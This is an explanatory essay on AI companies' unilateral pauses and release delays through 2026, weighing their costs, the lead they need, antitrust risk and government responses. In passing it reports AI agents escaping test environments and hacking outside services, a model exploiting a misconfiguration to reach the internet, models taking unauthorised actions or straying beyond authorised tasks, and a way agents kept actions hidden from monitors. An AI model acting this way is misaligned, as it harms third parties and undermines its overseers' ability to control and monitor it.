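In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but withheld the full version because people might use it for disinformation. It published larger versions in stages and the full model that November. By then two recent Brown University graduates had published their own version. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it lost little by waiting. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, is still unsure whether the decision was a marketing gimmick but leans towards thinking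 the worry was genuine. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since called it a "misplaced worry", according to Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*.

Google and Anthropic had more to lose when they held back chatbots. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but did not open it to the general public. Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei chose to keep testing it for safety because he feared that releasing it would start a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. Such a race began after OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

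Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same month Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public. Waiting to release Claude had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME. Amodei said in an interview reported in NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT* that the company had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI", and that the world had probably gained a few months.

Leakage was high here because OpenAI took the market that Anthropic had left open. But Anthropic recovered much of what it had lost. It gained credibility among people worried about AI safety because of its caution, and by 2024 it had raised more than $7 billion and was selling one of the most capable models available. Google had enough money, computing power and users to catch up.

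### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a written policy that sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. The company promised to pause training if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise did not depend on what rivals did.

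The policy faced a small test in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, says that Amodei ordered more tests even though competitors were preparing their own models and he was closing a large funding round. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei described the delay as painful.

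Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had set thresholds for ASL-4 but had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised the ASL system in October 2024. The company discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but did not highlight it in the main version history.

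In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Under the old rule, which Semafor described as a binary trigger, the company had to stop training once a model crossed a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy gave the company more discretion and committed it to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepted Kaplan's reasoning but objected that Anthropic would grade itself on its own goals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argued that the policy now contained "no commitments, only statements of intent". He thought Anthropic's earlier habit of treating broken promises as damaging had been good for safety.

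On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which supported a slowdown if other developers joined. According to Fudan University, the proposal required well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification, so both the United States and China would have to take part. The newsletter Tech Trenches argued that the pledge would never have to be kept because one of the required participants would never join.

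By the end of the year, however, Anthropic had delayed a major training run without waiting for anyone. A company can evidently hold back without having promised to. But because Anthropic no longer had a fixed trigger, outsiders could not predict the delay or show that it should have come sooner.

### The withholding of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic's testers had found that the model could discover and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the partners were to use the model to repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

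Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had planned to release Mythos in February but held it back until June. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". iXBT (2026), a Russian technology site, reports that Anthropic used the four months to build safeguards against misuse. Amodei also said publicly that he did not see distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, as a serious commercial threat. He was more worried that a copy would have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

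Anthropic may have had other reasons to wait. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's reporting, notes that Mythos was expensive to run and Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its existing products. Restricting the release also made the model harder for Chinese companies to distil. If Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve many customers, it gave up less revenue than a four-month delay suggests.

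Outsiders had better evidence about the danger than they usually do in such cases. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that he believed Anthropic because it had publicly demonstrated many bugs and the world's largest technology and security companies were cooperating with it. A false claim would have quickly come to light. According to Tech Trenches, the restriction failed to keep out an unauthorised group, which gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

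Meanwhile, OpenAI was finishing a product with advanced cybersecurity abilities and planned to offer it only to selected partners. This resembled Anthropic's restraint, but OpenAI may have made the decision independently because it faced the same danger. It had already started a pilot programme to give such tools to defenders first.

### The summer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or reach the internet. It later found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework.

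OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

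OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The new monitoring will continue after the pause, and OpenAI estimated that it would use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

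Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, after some of its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. The company had removed the models' normal safeguards for these tests, and in one case an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work. Fortune reports that the transfers began in April.

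The two largest rivals slowed down within weeks of each other, but this is weak evidence that one followed the other. Each had discovered that its models could attack outside organisations, which exposed it to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. In the ledger's terms, C was high for both companies even if neither expected the other to pause.

### OpenAI's autumn pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

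On 11 September Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories (Slashdot, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the next day, Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that extra time had become more useful because researchers could learn more from current models, but he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

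Altman drew the same distinction two days later, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He said OpenAI now prepared a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work would be safe, before any reinforcement learning run likely to make a model much more capable. Neither executive had promised to stop releasing models, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

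OpenAI soon had another reason to pause when one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company halted training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the breach to 2 September, while other accounts give 20 September. The later date fits better with OpenAI's statement that it resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which The Tribune quotes in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

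During the pause, OpenAI ordered teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Before resuming, the company fixed the weaknesses it had found and barred internet access during frontier training.

OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October, so for three weeks a rival that wanted to match the pause would have had no official notice that it had ended. The day before the announcement, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that in an earlier pilot review they had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators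 had not verified this.

On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorised tasks. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, was already on the market, so OpenAI still had a leading product to sell. It also had a strong commercial reason not to sell an agent that might exceed customers' instructions.

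### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a large model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

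Anthropic wanted to protect the new model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and to align the model better with human intentions. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company had already moved dozens of engineers from increasing its models' capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had started training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some of the lost time.

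Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays". The pause was partial, since the company had continued to update its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable.

Anthropic began a 14-day waiting period for newly trained models that advance the frontier. During that time, it does not use them for research meant to make later models more capable, though researchers can still use older models for this work. Alignment, safety and security research is exempt. Amodei called the rule an experiment and a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement. He wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

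A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, could surpass humans. The limits would rise as safety improved. OpenAI asked other laboratories to join it in committing never to build superintelligence if that meant giving up human control. Tech Trenches points out that the proposal had no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. It was a call for shared rules and included no new delay at OpenAI to match Anthropic's.

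### Delaying a release, delaying training and stopping research

These halts differ in how much they slow the development of AI. A company that delays a release loses sales, but it has already built the model and can sell it later. In the meantime, it can use the model internally, including to help design the next one. The delay protects the public from misuse for a time, but it may not slow frontier development at all.

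Delaying training postpones the new abilities themselves, but researchers can meanwhile test ideas on smaller models and prepare the data and software for the postponed run. A six-week delay in training therefore does not necessarily make the finished model six weeks late. Stopping research would also prevent that preparation, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped research in 2026.

| Halt in 2026 | What stopped | Length | What continued |
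|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos | General release | Four months | Access for partners |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products |
| Anthropic, summer | Some reinforcement learning and new product features | Several weeks | Other training |
| OpenAI, autumn | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Security tests using agents |
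| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned public release | No end date reported | Work on other models |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Smaller research and updates to existing models |
| Anthropic, from November | General release of new frontier models | Until misuse detection improves | Updates to existing models |

The 14-day rule limits one tool that researchers use, but does not delay training or release. Such a limit matters more as AI does more of the research. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. If progress is twice as fast, six weeks now brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did a year earlier. METR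 cautioned that its evidence from staff was very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### What other developers did

Google kept releasing models while Anthropic was preparing its delay. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", which Amodei wanted to slow.

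Other companies released models during the earlier pauses. 9to5Mac reported that xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Bloomberg reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash model on 21 August. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

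Rivals kept going, but these releases are not evidence that they sped up because OpenAI or Anthropic had paused. A model released in November depends on planning and training done in earlier months. To measure leakage, an outsider would have to know whether a competitor started a training run sooner, bought more computing power or won customers because of the pause. Companies seldom announce when they begin training, so outsiders cannot reliably compare what Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers trained in those weeks with what they had planned.

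### Whether Anthropic made a real sacrifice

Amodei claims Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to follow its mission. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI has also acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

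Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case against taking the November delay at face value. Anthropic never published its original start date, and nobody outside the company can see when the run begins. A move from November to January could be a delay of anywhere from the promised six weeks to about thirteen. The company also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to proceed.

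Anthropic had told investors about the delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay. The prospectus put the delay at "more than a month" and gave the reason as protecting the model's weights from theft. Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But the company presented the decision to investors as a risk and later to the public as leadership on safety. Protecting the weights also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, since a thief could use them to compete with it.

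Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These releases show that the delay did not reduce what the company had to sell that autumn, but they are poor evidence that it did no commercial harm, because a postponed training run affects products that would have come out months later. Anthropic may be at a disadvantage in 2027 if a competitor releases a better model before the next Claude is ready.

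Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence of how much the company gave up. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy them. Investors who had read the prospectus also already knew about the delay, so the share price should already have reflected its cost.

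The 14-day rule is even harder to check. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches found no sign that anyone outside the company monitors the waiting period or that Anthropic publishes a record of how it uses new models. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators to verify such commitments, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. They could in principle inspect training schedules and computing logs. But Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

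Some critics suspect that Anthropic's restraint is meant to win laws that would hurt its competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said that rules for frontier laboratories would favour incumbents that could afford large teams of lawyers. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had made a similar accusation in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees. He argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while the debate over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry.

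In October, journalists obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After criticism, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the language on state law. Six weeks later, Amodei called for much stronger federal powers and wrote that states should be free to go further. The change may be a response to criticism, but critics can fairly ask which version Anthropic will support in private.

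## Whether the conditions for stopping alone hold for AI

Most of the halts at AI companies in 2026 lasted weeks or a few months. A company can recover most of what it postpones for that long, so V − R in the ledger is small and a modest benefit can justify the delay. A halt of several years is much harder to justify because the potential gain is very large and rivals are close behind. The calculation is different for governments because they count military power as well as revenue, and their own citizens would suffer much of the harm.

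### What a company would give up

DuPont in 1988 and 3M in 2000 each gave up products that brought in about 2% of their sales. Almost all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business depends on frontier models, the most capable AI models. Shortly before Anthropic listed its shares in November, Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reported that the listing could value the company at about $1.4 trillion. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could justify giving up frontier models permanently to protect its reputation, because it would have little other business left to protect. Google and Meta could more easily afford to give them up because they earn most of their money from advertising.

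Even a slower pace can worry investors. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in September after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. He cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so commercial setbacks at these companies could hurt the wider economy. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing, while Amodei went ahead with Anthropic's. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions.

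During a short halt, the best substitute for a new model is the one already on sale. Anthropic could postpone its next training run and keep updating Claude, but this would work only until a rival released something clearly better. Narrower systems, such as models built only to design proteins, might provide some of the medical benefits Amodei hopes for, but they could not replace a general assistant that writes, programs and answers questions. DuPont expected to profit from its CFC substitutes, but AI developers have no obvious equivalent.

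A company that pauses training can resume easily at first, as OpenAI did after 11 days in the autumn, because it keeps its chips, data and staff. R falls as the halt goes on, because a company that resumes after its rivals have overtaken it regains its ability to train models but not its market.

### How much delay a lead can buy

Amodei has said that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Other developers are further back. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

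There is more disagreement about China. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its dominance by slowing down. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), describes Chinese models as often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if the worry is that China would go on to push the frontier forward. Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure, since a developer can match a rival's current models on some tests and still be unable to build the next generation first.

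A lead limits how long a company can hold back without losing its place. Suppose that two developers normally progress at the same speed and the leader is L weeks ahead. During a slowdown the leader works at a fraction f of normal speed, and the follower at r times normal speed. The follower draws level after L/(r − f) weeks, provided that r is greater than f. With a lead of 12 weeks, the results are:

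| Follower's speed | Leader stops completely | Leader works at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of normal | 16 weeks | 48 weeks |
| Normal | 12 weeks | 24 weeks |
| One and a half times normal | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |

If the leader stops, a follower might speed up because it wins the leader's customers and investors, or slow down if it usually learns from the leader's new models. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract abilities from models such as Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the method. If the agencies are right, a leader that stops releasing new models also slows down some of the companies behind it.

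If the follower keeps to its normal speed, the leader will have lost 12 weeks of progress by the time the follower catches up, whether it stops or only slows down. In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two to align models with human intentions before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A developer that is three months ahead can't provide that delay alone without losing its lead. This is a strong argument for coordination, which he says would let companies take the time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the American lead.

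According to a newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026), Anthropic's rewritten policy no longer commits the company to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous work if it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The policy therefore constrains Anthropic least when the race is closest, which is also when *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that developers will take the least care.

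### What rivals would take over

Rivals would probably take over most of the sales that a lone developer gave up, since several companies offer similar assistants. OpenAI did so when Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022. But rivals may make up for less of the lost progress when a developer stops advancing the frontier. Amodei concedes that a company in the lead accelerates the field. If he is right, its rivals should progress a little more slowly when it slows down.

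He still wants Anthropic to lead, because he thinks a leading company can do more to push others towards safer practices, which he calls the "race to the top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Mowshowitz likes this method but doubts the bargain as a whole, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to be careful. He considers even Anthropic's standard of care woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can still set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic would lose less influence by slowing down than its strategy implies.

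Amodei's best answer is that the danger depends on how developers build AI as well as on how fast, so it could rise if a careless developer took over a careful one's customers, investment and staff. This answer relies on the claim that Anthropic is substantially safer than its competitors, but the incidents of 2026 affected Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's.

Smaller developers object that a slowdown would entrench the current leaders. Bellamy argues that whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, told NPR that a slowdown the companies coordinated privately would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most computing power, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that rivals shut out of the market might have to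 sell themselves to the leaders or close.

The complaint applies to a freeze on everyone. When only a leader stops, the companies behind it can try to catch up, so a small developer ought to welcome that. A joint limit could also leave followers free to advance to the current frontier. This would remove much of Bellamy's objection but not Frosst's, because the leaders would keep their computing power and customers while they waited.

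### Whether the builder bears enough of the harm

DuPont's shareholders bore very little of the harm from a thinner ozone layer. An AI developer might bear more of the harm from its own product, since losing control of a powerful system could ruin the company and kill the people who run it. Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. He also fears that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

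Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, argued in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma. If powerful AI is likely to destroy everyone, including whoever builds it, finishing first is no advantage, and a developer that understands this has a selfish reason to stop. Martin, by contrast, thinks the companies do see a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

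The payoffs from *Racing to the Precipice* show what the disagreement depends on: 1 for a developer's own success, 1 − e for a rival's and 0 for a disaster, where e is enmity. Suppose that two evenly matched developers are racing and the chance of disaster is 40%. If one stops, the other can afford more care and the chance falls to 20%. Then:

Racing: 0.6 × (1 − e/2)

Stopping: 0.8 × (1 − e)

The variable e measures how much a developer dislikes its rival's success. When e is 0.2, racing is worth 0.54 to the developer and stopping is worth 0.64, so a selfish developer should stop even though its rival will build the AI. Stopping remains the better choice as long as e is below 0.4.

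Both parts of the example can be disputed. Anthropic and OpenAI have at least three large American competitors, which might keep racing one another. If the chance of disaster stayed at 40% after one company left, stopping would be worse than continuing for any company that cared at all who won. People also disagree about the danger. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 1% sees little reason to stop, and the developers with the lowest estimates are the most likely to remain. Grace's argument is therefore strongest when the danger is large and obvious to everyone, and when few rivals are left.

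The private costs of developing AI have grown faster than agreement about whether it could cause a catastrophe. On 12 November four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. They claim that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and by interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. A victory would bind all five companies, so none could take over work that another had to stop. But the groups have not yet won an order, and Tom's Guide notes that existing products are unaffected for now.

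Ordinary liability could also make waiting worthwhile. If a company would have to pay for $300 billion of damage, a delay that reduced the chance of that damage by one percentage point would be worth $3 billion to it. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety laws. Mowshowitz agrees but does not think liability is enough on its own. One reason to doubt that it is enough is that a company can lose no more than it owns, so a disaster that does damage worth ten times its assets costs it no more than one that just bankrupts it.

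### Whether rivals can see and match a halt

Outsiders can see when a company stops releasing models, but not when it stops training them. To address this, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. If a trusted evaluator could confirm that Anthropic had stopped a training run, OpenAI would have less reason to suspect a trick.

Karpf objects that bank supervisors have power because the government requires them and can impose large fines, while evaluators who depend on a company's permission have neither advantage. He expects many evaluators to be paid much less than the engineers beside them and to end up applying for jobs at the company they are checking. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, which it audited before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. His criticism would be much weaker if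 evaluators were required by law and paid independently, which is partly what Amodei has proposed to Congress.

As with nuclear tests and anti-satellite missiles, AI companies have been more willing to match a rival's restraint when they have to give up little. On 12 September, the day Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI gave up no training or sales, so this was a much smaller sacrifice than matching a halt would have been. When Anthropic postponed its training run in November, no large competitor announced a matching delay.

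### The antitrust suit over a joint slowdown

The responses to Amodei's essay also led to a lawsuit. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal district court for Northern California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this will make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

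The plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay within hours. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company that slows down by itself for safety. They also accept that companies may ask Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation or an exemption.

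American antitrust law distinguishes between a company's independent decision and an agreement among competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides independently to develop its products more slowly has made no agreement, and its customers can go to a competitor. If the leading competitors agree to slow down together, customers have no better alternative. A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous.

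The plaintiffs still have to show an agreement. Courts don't usually treat similar behaviour by competitors as proof of one, and public support for an essay may reflect only a shared opinion. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the alleged deal, which makes a firm commitment to slow down harder to infer. The plaintiffs can answer that executives can reach an agreement without a secret meeting if they invite one another to hold back and accept in public on the same day.

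By mid-November, the case had not reached the question of whether the companies broke the law. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the company's case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on 16 November).

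Under antitrust law, the safest kind of restraint is also the hardest to sustain. A company that stops alone faces little legal risk but may lose its market. If it instead promises to stop when its rivals do, or asks them to follow, a court might see this as an offer to coordinate. A company therefore risks an antitrust case if it follows Osgood's advice to governments, which was to announce each step and invite the rival to reciprocate.

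Amodei expected this legal problem and asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not need an exemption or a new law to start work. Companies can admit evaluators or strengthen their security without an exemption, but an agreed limit on the speed of development is much closer to the illegal agreement the plaintiffs allege.

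### What a government would give up

For a government, the potential gains from AI include military power, and estimates of that gain range from useful to decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a case in which only the United States has AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. The United States might use it to design new weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or run extremely effective influence campaigns. Some writers go further and predict a decisive strategic advantage, which would let one country impose its preferences on the others indefinitely.

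Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may be impossible. To gain it, a country would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a tolerable level, including harm from its rivals' nuclear weapons. If nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, a nuclear power that stops alone can fall behind without risking its existence, much as Nixon could give up biological weapons. If deterrence does not survive, falling behind may be worse than almost any other outcome the government has to weigh.

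Amodei rejects a pause because he fears authoritarian states would build AI first, expects AI to bring great benefits, and believes developers can build it safely. He favours slowing down, however, because he thinks the American advantage over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Martin offers another argument for slowing down. Many people in the industry assume that any technology that can be invented eventually will be. If they are right, an indefinite pause would be impractical, but slowing development somewhat could still give society time to put protections in place.

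Mowshowitz answers that the concern about authoritarian states applies to a pause that China does not join. He thinks the American lead is longer than Amodei does, so he considers the danger manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice and then stop if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely.

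Relying on a long lead is risky because it could shrink without warning. AI now helps to build its successors, so a follower with a good enough model might speed up sharply. An intelligence agency that overestimated the lead would discover its mistake only after the leader had used up the lead. But this uncertainty is a reason to hold back for months rather than years, and Mowshowitz's argument still holds reasonably well for short delays.

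A government, unlike a company, can reduce leakage by restricting a rival's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Amodei wants the United States to maintain and strengthen these export controls while it slows its own companies down. In the ledger's terms, the controls lower λ but may also lower p. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation would look like from Beijing's side if Washington wanted help with safety while denying China computing power.

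Governments have more reason than companies to act to prevent harm, because a government is responsible for everyone in the country. The American government could justify cutting CFCs unilaterally by the skin cancers this would prevent at home. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the harm a country would prevent by stopping AI development alone, and an AI that a foreign developer failed to control could attack American computers as easily as an American one could.

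### How Washington and Beijing responded

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's September essay. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He later wrote that China was the only one happy about the fears of AI going rogue. His reasoning is consistent if winning matters as much as he says, but that does not by itself show that a short delay would make the United States lose.

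He has since softened slightly. The Associated Press reported in November that he had encouraged companies to police themselves but had said he was open to more guardrails. The Democrats who won control of Congress that month wanted regulation. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, has proposed a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that people remain in control.

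China's foreign ministry said that all parties should work together on AI, and that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt its governance. The state-run Global Times was harsher, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" because it combined a call for global safety with measures to contain China. Beijing's objection resembles that of the smaller developers, since a country that joins a freeze while it is behind agrees to stay behind. Chinese officials have also shown concern about the danger. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks, and Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI.

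The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Sharing these reports doesn't require either government to give up any AI development, so each can take part with little trust in the other. A limit on development would be harder to agree on. Amodei writes that any agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be narrow enough that cheating would not threaten national survival. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 met both conditions, because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests and continue testing underground.

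### Preventive war and restraint in using AI

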